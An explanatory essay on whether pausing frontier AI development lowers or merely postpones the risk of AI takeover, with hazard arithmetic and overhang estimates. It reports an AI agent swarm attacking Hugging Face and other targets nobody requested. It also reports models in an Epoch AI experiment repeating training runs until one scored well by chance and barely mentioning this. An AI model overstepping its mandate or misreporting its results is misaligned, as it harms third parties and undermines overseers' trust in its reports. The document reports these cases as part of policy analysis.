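# Whether a pause on frontier AI development removes risk or only postpones it

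## What would a pause stop, and what would count as removing risk?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of this work. Their main input is compute, which means both the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation these perform. A company splits its compute between serving paying customers (called inference), research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

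A pause halts improvement of the most capable models for a set or open-ended time. A single company, a country, or every developer at once can pause. Pacing slows improvement instead of halting it. The main worry behind both is that AI systems could permanently escape human control, which is what "catastrophe" means here. A pause would delay such a catastrophe, but it is much harder to say whether it would make one less likely, since companies may train the postponed models once the pause ends.

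### What the proposals would stop

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which drew more than 31,000 signatures but did not lead to a pause. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked for a public and verifiable halt, with a government moratorium if the companies would not act quickly, and for laboratories and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the call did not extend to AI research in general or to systems already on the market.

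Other proposals tie the end of the pause to a condition instead of a date. The Future of Life Institute has since gathered about 134,000 signatures for a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a broader proposal from the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. The ban covers all three because a halt to training alone would leave chip factories and algorithm research running, which could create an overhang, a buildup of capacity ready for use when the halt ends.

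A compute cap limits how much of a company's compute goes into making models more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Raising the customer share to 100 percent would turn the cap into a full pause. Even then, it warns, companies could generate training data in advance, and human engineers would keep making inference cheaper.

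The same group offers two looser forms of pacing. One would let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months ago. The other would cap the risk itself, for example at 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. A risk cap wouldn't ban specific activities in advance, so a company could keep advancing as long as it could argue convincingly that the next step was safe.

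### Who wants a slowdown in late 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier development. They were asking for the means to slow down later, as the blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, in reply to critics who read the statement as a call to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Soares thought it too soft, and doubted that "security measures" or "oversight" would work against a machine that improves itself.

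In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive gives two reasons for slowing capability gains (Amodei, 2026): AI has begun to speed up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He says that pacing does not mean halting model training. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), the plan was supported by Elon Musk and by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis.

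Two proposals from the same autumn would stop development outright. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar drafted a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks would exempt narrow models, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold,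 and let laboratories keep selling access to their existing models.

The objectors give different reasons for opposing the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that each company already has the incentive and the means to train its models safely, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia says that market forces make new laws unnecessary; Huamani quotes both. According to Constantin, Max Hodak, a founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told the panel on which Hendrycks spoke that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Bostrom is concerned about the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure, and he calculates that even a high risk of disaster can be worth accepting for people now alive. He does see value in a short pause late in development, though he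 warns that a badly run one could do more harm than good.

Most of these arguments concern whether a pause is needed and what its drawbacks would be. They leave open whether a pause, once in force, would make catastrophe less likely. Amodei comes closer to that question, because he judges a delay by what people could learn during it. He thought the 2023 proposal made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time, so he could not see what anyone would do with the extra months. He now thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

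### How to add up danger

Whether a pause removes risk depends on how it changes the total risk between now and a point at which the danger is past, such as the arrival of very capable AI that remains under human control. Compared with not pausing, a pause removes risk if it lowers that total, adds risk if it raises it, and postpones risk if the total stays the same but people face it later.

The unit for this sum is the hazard, the chance per month that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard added up over a period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is

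P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month lasts a year, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe in March can happen only if none happened in January or February. The formula can also be used to find the cumulative hazard, H, from a probability. If the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, the chance of avoiding one is 25 percent, so e^(−H) = 1/4 and H = ln 4, about 1.386.

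Unlike probabilities, cumulative hazards (H) add, so halving H does not halve the probability. Halving an H of 1.386 lowers the probability from 75 to 50 percent, not to 37.5 percent. The difference shrinks when the risk is small. A 10 percent probability corresponds to an H of 0.105, and halving that H gives a probability of 5.1 percent.

### State hazard and step hazard

The comparison also needs a distinction between state risks and step risks, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk, because without efforts to deflect them, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by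 2029. Its clearest candidate for a step risk is the arrival of superintelligence.

In this original form, the state is the world before superintelligence, with its asteroids, wars and engineered diseases. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delay prolongs exposure to all of them, so it reduces total risk only if the gain in AI safety outweighs that exposure. Bostrom thought in 2014 that a small gain would be enough because, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, he judged these state risks to be low next to the step risk from AI.

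Gan applies the distinction inside AI development, and that is the version the arithmetic below uses. State hazard accrues for every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard accrues with every advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. He compares the two to mountaineering, where each day spent high up carries a danger and so does each stretch climbed. Let capability F run from 0 at the start of the dangerous period to 1 at the end. For a path without pauses or safety research, the cumulative hazard is

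H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Here h is the state hazard per month at capability F, t′ is the time the developer spends per unit of capability at that level, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Speed enters only through t′, in the first integral, so slower development increases the total state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. No step hazard accrues during a full pause, but the developer still faces it when development resumes.

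### The 18-month, 75 percent scenario

The formula needs numbers for a full-speed path, meaning development with no pause or slowdown. The AI Futures Project offers some "for the sake of example". It assumes a takeoff period of 18 months, from when AI fully automates software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group guesses that the chance might fall to around 40 percent under a good system of risk assessment.

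Several economic models from late 2026 use these figures, with similar warnings. Gan says they are judgments, not estimates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents its scenario as illustrative, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range. Gan also cites much lower numbers. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. These lower numbers measure something slightly different, since a forecast for the whole century includes futures in which developers slow down or the takeoff period never comes.

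A reader who prefers the lower figures can still use the scenario, because a proportional cut in cumulative hazard applies to any starting point. The cut that takes a 75 percent risk to 50 percent also takes 25 percent to about 13, and 5 percent to about 2.5. The reduction is 25 percentage points in the first case but only about 2.5 in the last, which matters a great deal to anyone weighing a pause against its downsides.

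Gan also assumes that half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard, and that three quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the full-speed path crosses in roughly the last three months. Counting danger only up to a calendar date can therefore make any pause look good. Suppose development stops for about three months at the start and nobody learns anything. By month 18 the developers have only reached the point they would otherwise have reached at month 15, and the chance of catastrophe up to that date is about 30 percent instead of 75. But they still have to cross the most dangerous stretch, and by the end of the takeoff period the chance is back at 75 percent, so the pause only postponed the risk.

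The table works through some simple cases from Gan's values, counting danger to the end of the takeoff period each time.

| Path | State hazard | Step hazard | Total H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 75% |
| 12-month pause at the start, no learning | 0.721 | 0.693 | 1.414 | 76% |
| Half speed throughout, no extra learning | 1.386 | 0.693 | 2.079 | 87.5% |
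| 12-month pause that halves all later hazard | 0.375 | 0.347 | 0.721 | 51% |
| 12-month pause, no learning, then double speed with a speed penalty | 0.375 | 1.386 | 1.761 | 83% |

If nobody learns anything during a pause and the step hazard is fixed, the pause postpones nearly all the risk and adds a little. In Gan's scenario, the first model of the takeoff period carries a state hazard of only about 0.00235 a month, so a year of waiting adds 0.028. Under the same assumptions, developing at half speed adds much more risk, because it doubles the time spent with every model, including the most dangerous ones.

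The result changes quickly if researchers learn something during the pause. In the table's fourth path, the year of waiting still adds 0.028 of state hazard, but research done in that year halves all later hazard, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 51 percent. The halving is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The break-even point is more informative. A year's pause at the start reduces total risk if it lowers later hazard by more than about 2 percent. That low threshold depends on the early models posing as little risk as Gan assumes. By the end of the full-speed path, the state hazard is around 0.6 a month, so a single idle month there would add more than twenty times as much hazard as the whole year at the start.

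The last row drops the assumption that total step hazard does not depend on speed. In Gan's formula, monthly step hazard rises in proportion to speed, so a developer who moves twice as fast faces twice the monthly danger for half as many months. If the danger rises more steeply than speed, a fast catch-up after a pause could add risk. Suppose that doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard, perhaps because testers have no time to examine one model before the next arrives. A pause followed by development at double speed then gives an 83 percent chance of catastrophe, higher than with no pause, even though the faster pace halves the time spent exposed to each model. Going slowly is not necessarily safer under this assumption. Half speed would halve the total step hazard but double the total state hazard, and the chance of catastrophe would be 82 percent unless people used the extra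 months to learn something.

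## What builds up while development is paused?

During a pause, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding better ways to train models. A developer who resumed after a year might then make up much of the lost ground in a few months. Most of the paths in the table above leave out this catch-up, because they assume that developers resume with the chips and methods they had when they stopped. The size of the catch-up depends on a few growth rates, some of which researchers have measured.

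### The hardware overhang argument

Hardware overhang is compute that builds up during a pause, unused for frontier development, and that developers can apply as soon as the pause ends. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered a scenario in which computers become powerful enough for human-level AI before anyone knows how to program it. Whoever then found the right program could run it fast and in many copies, because the machines would already exist. OpenAI made a related argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, a month before the open letter that called for a pause. It favored reaching human-level AI sooner, partly because there would then be less spare compute to speed up later progress.

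After the letter, the same reasoning became an objection to pausing. Jeffrey Heninger gave the simplest version in December 2023, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* In his scenario, governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so the first models after it can use far more compute than any before it, and capabilities rise quickly until they return to their old trend. This requires that companies keep buying chips during the ban, that they can combine those chips in large training runs, and that the ban really ends.

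### How fast compute grows

Gan cites an estimate that training compute doubles about every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. Companies achieve this by spending more, getting more compute for each dollar, and giving their largest run more of their chips or more time. Longer runs don't build up anything that companies could use after a pause, so an overhang has to come from more spending and better chips.

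Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gives a rough rate of improvement for chips. If compute per dollar follows it, the same budget buys 1.41 times as much compute each year, and spending has to grow by the remaining factor of 2.8. Ben Cottier and colleagues found a similar figure in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. Chip production mostly follows spending, since chipmakers expand when customers order more.

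Chips would probably keep improving for a while under almost any pause, because chipmakers plan their products years ahead, but progress might slow. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors (GPUs), which most developers train on, and the only market for Google's TPUs, so AI Impacts expects less progress in both if regulation cuts demand.

Over Heninger's five years, compute would rise about a thousandfold if it grew fourfold a year. With a constant budget and Moore's law alone, a company could afford a run only 5.7 times as large as before. The hardware argument therefore depends mostly on whether people would keep spending.

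### Would investors keep paying?

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) thinks they would not. On this view, only Moore's law and growing investment drive AI forward, and progress no longer looks exponential once one controls for the money put in. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring on an AI winter, a long period with little funding, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress.

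Heninger had expected much the same in 2023. New technologies often depend on promises of future profit, and even a temporary ban gives investors reason to doubt those promises. Venture capital could return quickly after a ban, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer to win back. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, the venture investor Cahn (2026) describes funding that is already fragile without a pause. AI stocks fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 because investors decided that spending on data centers was unsustainable, with too much of the money circulating among the same companies. He also reports that capabilities were jumping upward at the time, so technical progress was evidently not enough to keep investors confident.

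The opposite expectation rests on revenue. A company barred from training new models can still sell access to its old ones, and the AI Futures Project names this as the clearest use for the compute that a pause would free. Hendrycks would also allow it. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a single company that pauses and moves its staff to alignment research and products instead of laying them off, which would also keep the research team together. A paused company with more than enough customers has good reason to keep buying chips. Those chips would be in use all day, but they would still count as an overhang because the company could switch them to training when the pause ended.

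How many chips pile up therefore depends on the kind of pause. A halt to training alone would leave a profitable business that keeps buying chips, whereas the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would also cover computing infrastructure. Two common objections to a pause, that it would bring on an AI winter and that it would let chips pile up, also conflict with each other, because few chips would pile up if investors fled.

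A slowdown in spending shrinks the overhang less than one might expect. Suppose that a company's stock of compute is growing fourfold a year when a pause begins, that compute per dollar follows Moore's law, and that no chips wear out. At that moment the company is buying compute at a yearly rate of about 1.4 times its stock. If its spending stops growing, the stock still reaches 2.7 times its original size after 12 months. If spending instead falls by half on the first day, the stock reaches 1.8 times its original size, and it stays the same size only if the company stops buying compute completely.

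### From a stock of chips to one training run

A company that quadruples its chips during a pause may not be able to train on all of them as soon as the pause ends. In a large training run, many thousands of chips work on one model and continually exchange results, so they need very fast connections. If the company spent the pause serving customers, it may have spread its new chips over many sites, and it would have to turn some of those customers away to free the chips for training.

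Increasing the scale of training causes failures. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes what tends to go wrong as models, clusters and run times grow: memory and bandwidth run out, and the corrections that training applies to the model can grow out of control or fade to nothing. Much research on model design has gone into pushing back these limits. Engineers normally face these problems one at a time, as each run is somewhat larger than the last. After a pause, they would have to either face several at once or increase the scale in steps, which takes time. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, cites outside estimates of three to four months for a single run of the largest kind.

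Data can also run short. Larger training runs can usually use more text, but Patel and Han point out that the supply of internet text is essentially fixed and that refining it helps only up to a point. They have not tested how well AI-generated text can fill the gap, although laboratories use it widely.

A hardware overhang would still exist despite all of this, but the resulting gains in AI capability would arrive over several months or more rather than in a jump on the day the pause ends.

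### What happened to other technologies

Heninger searched the history of other technologies for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology then grew fast enough to return to its old trend. He found none. He looked at several hundred graphs, drawn from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track cost and output over time, and from 21 case studies that AI Impacts had collected for a project on abrupt progress. Where he saw a pause and a recovery, he looked up the causes. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully allowed again.

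The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Heninger notes that the record had little economic value, so few people invested in it. If it had been worth more, someone might have built a jet car sooner, and the jump would have been smaller.

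Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but technical problems caused the stall in their capacity, not a pause. The next generation needed three technical changes to work together, and capacity leapt when engineers had all three. Particle accelerators show the same stops and starts, also for technical reasons. American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, looked more promising as an example because industry in general advanced during the ban and other countries kept making alcohol. Heninger found no usable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

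He offers other explanations for the missing jumps besides the loss of money and talent. One is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. Even supporters of nuclear power don't expect a full catch-up. They think lighter regulation could bring construction costs back down to 1960s levels, about a tenth of today's, but they don't claim that costs would fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

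The study is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest. Most of the technologies in it never went through an external halt, so an overhang could not have appeared. Heninger does not count how many did, so we cannot use the one partial match to estimate how often halts lead to overhang. AI also differs from the sample in ways that could make overhang more or less likely. Its main input has been growing about fourfold a year, much faster than the power of car engines ever did, so a lot of that input could build up during even a short pause. But the builders of record cars got their jet engines because air forces and airlines had paid for them, while AI companies pay for most of their own chips. During a pause, only those companies' customers could provide similar outside funding. Heninger thinks overhang is plausible and would be bad, but that AI would more likely resume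 at its old pace or a slower one.

### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic overhang is the stock of better training methods that researchers find during a pause but have not yet applied at full scale. To compare it with hardware, researchers express the gain from better methods as an equivalent increase in chips. A method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute is equivalent to having three times as many chips. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

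*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of the yearly gain from algorithmic progress and treats them as being in close agreement. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. In 2025, Amodei guessed about 4 times a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues got about 3 times a year from the falling price of using open models, after dividing out the decline in hardware prices.

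All of these figures come from years in which compute was also growing quickly, so they do not show how fast methods would improve if large training runs stopped. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the pace would hold in a second paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold from small experiments and a survey of the literature. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run, above all the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer that underlies today's language models. Researchers confined to small experiments could easily overlook such an advance because its benefit is barely visible at that scale.

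Patel and Han also found modest gains at small scale. They trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from each period between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below the three estimates, although the experiment left out everything companies keep secret. Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little, since its main achievement was to make larger amounts of compute usable.

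Research on small machines keeps producing results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), 36 people set 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026. METR cautions that the records leave out failed ideas, and that a model with 124 million parameters may benefit from different changes than one with more than 100 billion.

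These findings suggest that a pause on large training runs would slow the improvement of methods without stopping it, though nobody has measured how large the slowdown would be.

### The jump in pretraining in 2026

OpenAI may recently have gone through something like an overhang of its own. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported these scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5, hoping that developers would adopt the measure for shared safety standards.

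METR fitted a trend to these scores, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and he takes the new data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating.

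gw argues for a less dramatic explanation, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which left enough time for one or two more large training runs. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its technical problems, applied the methods it had accumulated over two years, and then used up a compute overhang in stages. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone proposing another explanation should have to show that it is better.

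If gw is right, stored methods and chips can turn into better models within months, faster than one would expect from Heninger's cases. But the episode resembles the optical cables more than the land speed record. Technical trouble caused the stall, so the company had good reason to keep paying for chips and researchers throughout, and investors had no ban to worry about.

The size of the jump is also uncertain. Mowshowitz mentions that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text. Broader measures of capability show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain why the loss broke its trend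 and two capability indexes did not.

### Can AI invent the methods?

The rates so far describe research done mainly by people. If AI systems could do it alone, a company could use idle chips to develop better methods during a pause, and the algorithmic overhang might grow much faster than three times a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

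Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a technique for improving a model after pretraining. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training down. Correcting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying methods already available to Sol. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

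Both models also inflated their scores. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their write-ups hardly mentioned this, so a person would have to check all such work. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training did better but still fell short of it, which suggests that models struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out. The test covers only one invention. Owen and Bye add that models are improving exceptionally fast and did far better than they would have a year earlier. If a pause began in late 2026, the speed of research would at first still depend mostly on human researchers. In a longer pause, the existing models would not get better at research unless the rules let companies keep improving them without large training runs.

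### Why research is harder to stop than training

A frontier training run needs a huge data center and chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments can track and control. Algorithmic research can be done with much less, and the NanoGPT contestants needed only eight chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that this makes algorithmic research much harder to monitor and prevent than access to compute. During a long pause, he adds, any compute that escapes the restrictions becomes more potent as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a cluster too small to matter today could in two years do work that now requires one nine times its size. To keep capabilities constant by limiting compute, a government would have to cut the permitted amount by two thirds every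 year, and hidden projects would keep getting easier.

The companies' own proposals would let a good deal of research continue. Irving notes that a pausing company might stop only its frontier runs, or might also stop small-scale research on capabilities. Pachocki's narrower suggestion is that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replies that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. That stage can add a lot of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that companies under such a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

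In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on pretraining loss would allow. He compared models with publicly available trained weights and found that, at equal pretraining loss, progress was still 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds at the frontier, which Ivanov says is far from given, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Most of the remaining progress would reach users right away instead of building up, so the cap would be closer to pacing than to a pause.

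Companies can also stockpile data for future training runs. In Patel and Han's experiment, data accounted for the larger part of the gain in efficiency, though they expect careful data selection to matter less for large models. Companies can collect, filter and generate text without a frontier training run. The AI Futures Project expects them to build up generated data even under a full pause. It also describes a way around a rule that reserves all compute for outside customers. A customer could use a company's model to produce training data, grade the results and sell them back to the company. To prevent this, the group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or usage logs. It thinks harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce the limits on compute, but it would prefer auditors inside the companies.

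### Twelve months of pause in effective compute

Suppose that a pause lasts 12 months, that hardware grows fourfold, and that methods at their full rate triple the work each chip can do, the middle of the three estimates. Effective compute then grows 12-fold (4 × 3). If methods improve at half the rate, they gain in a year what they would otherwise gain in six months, a factor of √3, or about 1.73, and effective compute grows about 6.9-fold. If research on methods stops, effective compute grows fourfold, all from chips.

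A ratio like 6.9 is easier to judge when converted into months of ordinary growth. Without a pause, effective compute would have grown twelvefold over the year, so a stored gain of X equals 12 × ln X / ln 12 months of that growth. The table shows both the ratio and the months, and includes the earlier cases in which spending on chips stops growing, falls by half or ends.

| Spending on chips during the pause | Methods at full rate | Methods at half rate | No new methods |
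|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing (hardware ×4) | ×12 (12 months) | ×6.9 (9.3 months) | ×4 (6.7 months) |
| Stays level (hardware ×2.7) | ×8.0 (10.0 months) | ×4.6 (7.4 months) | ×2.7 (4.7 months) |
| Falls by half (hardware ×1.8) | ×5.5 (8.2 months) | ×3.2 (5.6 months) | ×1.8 (2.9 months) |
| Ends (hardware ×1) | ×3 (5.3 months) | ×1.7 (2.7 months) | ×1 (0 months) |

If chip purchases and research both continue in full during a 12-month pause (top left corner), a developer who could apply all the accumulated progress at once would return to the old trend immediately. If spending continues in full but there are no new methods, the developer can recover 6.7 of the 12 months, which leaves a lasting delay of 5.3 months. The delay lasts the full 12 months only if both chip purchases and research stop (bottom right corner).

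The months in the table are upper limits on how much a developer could recover. They assume that the developer can move every chip to training, that methods from small experiments work at full size, and that a training run takes no time, although a large one takes months. They also treat the two gains as independent, which work by Gundlach and colleagues calls into question.

The balance would shift toward methods if AI began to speed up research on them. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would ordinarily grow fortyfold a year, and a fourfold stock of chips would be worth only 4.5 months of that growth, compared with 6.7 before. Methods found during the pause would be worth 7.5 months, even if nobody bought any chips. If the pause stopped large training runs but let research continue, better methods would cancel most of the delay.

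## Is the faster progress after a pause more dangerous?

Critics of a pause worry mainly about what happens when developers start using the chips and methods built up during it. Progress would then be faster than it would have been without a pause, and perhaps too fast for anyone to keep it safe. This objection is limited, because AI could progress faster after a pause and still not get ahead of where it would have been with no pause.

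### Catch-up cannot overtake the full-speed path

If chip stocks and training methods grow no faster during a pause than they would have otherwise, then on any date after the pause a developer will have no more chips and no better methods than it would have had without one. Its models therefore cannot be more capable on that date, and a pause cannot make a dangerous model arrive earlier. The best case in the table above was a full recovery, with 12 months of stored growth after a 12-month pause. Any harm from catching up must come from the speed of development after the pause, or from a sudden jump past the capability levels in between.

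The limit would fail if a pause made these inputs grow faster. For example, a company might use its idle training clusters to experiment with new methods and discover more than it would have while busy with large runs. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests it would not, because the largest efficiency gains came from changes whose benefits barely show in small experiments.

### How much of the delay survives

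Gan has a formula for the delay that remains after catch-up. In his model, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Compute therefore quadruples every year, which by itself doubles research speed. Better models speed up research too, but that gain depends on their capability and not on the date, so it is the same at each capability level with or without a pause and cancels out of the comparison.

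Set the speed that comes from compute at 1 in month 0, so that it is 2^(t/12) in month t. The research done between two dates is then proportional to the difference between the speeds on those dates. On the full-speed path, the 18-month takeoff period takes 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units of research. A developer who pauses for the first 12 months resumes at a speed of 2 and needs the same 1.83 units, so the takeoff period ends in the month T when 2^(T/12) = 3.83:

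T = 12 × log₂ 3.83 = 23.2.

The 12-month pause thus delays the end of the takeoff period by 5.2 months, and development takes 11.2 months instead of 18. This is close to the 5.3-month delay in the previous section, for a pause in which chips accumulate but methods do not, but only by coincidence, because the two figures rest on different assumptions about what extra compute achieves.

The delay shrinks gradually, from 12 months at the first advance after the pause to six months at the midpoint of the capability range, which comes in month 21 instead of month 15. When development resumes, it is twice as fast as on the full-speed path at the same capability. This ratio falls to 1.35 by the end, when the models are most dangerous.

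The same formula works for pauses of other lengths:

| Pause at the start | Takeoff period ends | Delay that remains | Duration of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18.0 | 0 | 18.0 months |
| 6 months | Month 20.4 | 2.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 12 months | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | Month 30.5 | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | Month 39.6 | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |

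A longer pause preserves a larger share of its delay, but it also compresses the development that follows into fewer months. The last row is an extreme case because it requires companies to quadruple their compute every year for three years without a new model to sell, and it ignores the months that a single large training run takes.

More of the delay from a pause also remains if the pause starts later, because there is less development left during which to catch up. If the 12-month pause starts in month 12, the takeoff period ends 9.3 months later than it would have without a pause.

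### If nobody learns anything

In this model, an early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe even if safety research achieves nothing. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent to about 70 percent. The corresponding pause in the first section's table raised it to 76 percent, only because the developer there resumed at the old speed.

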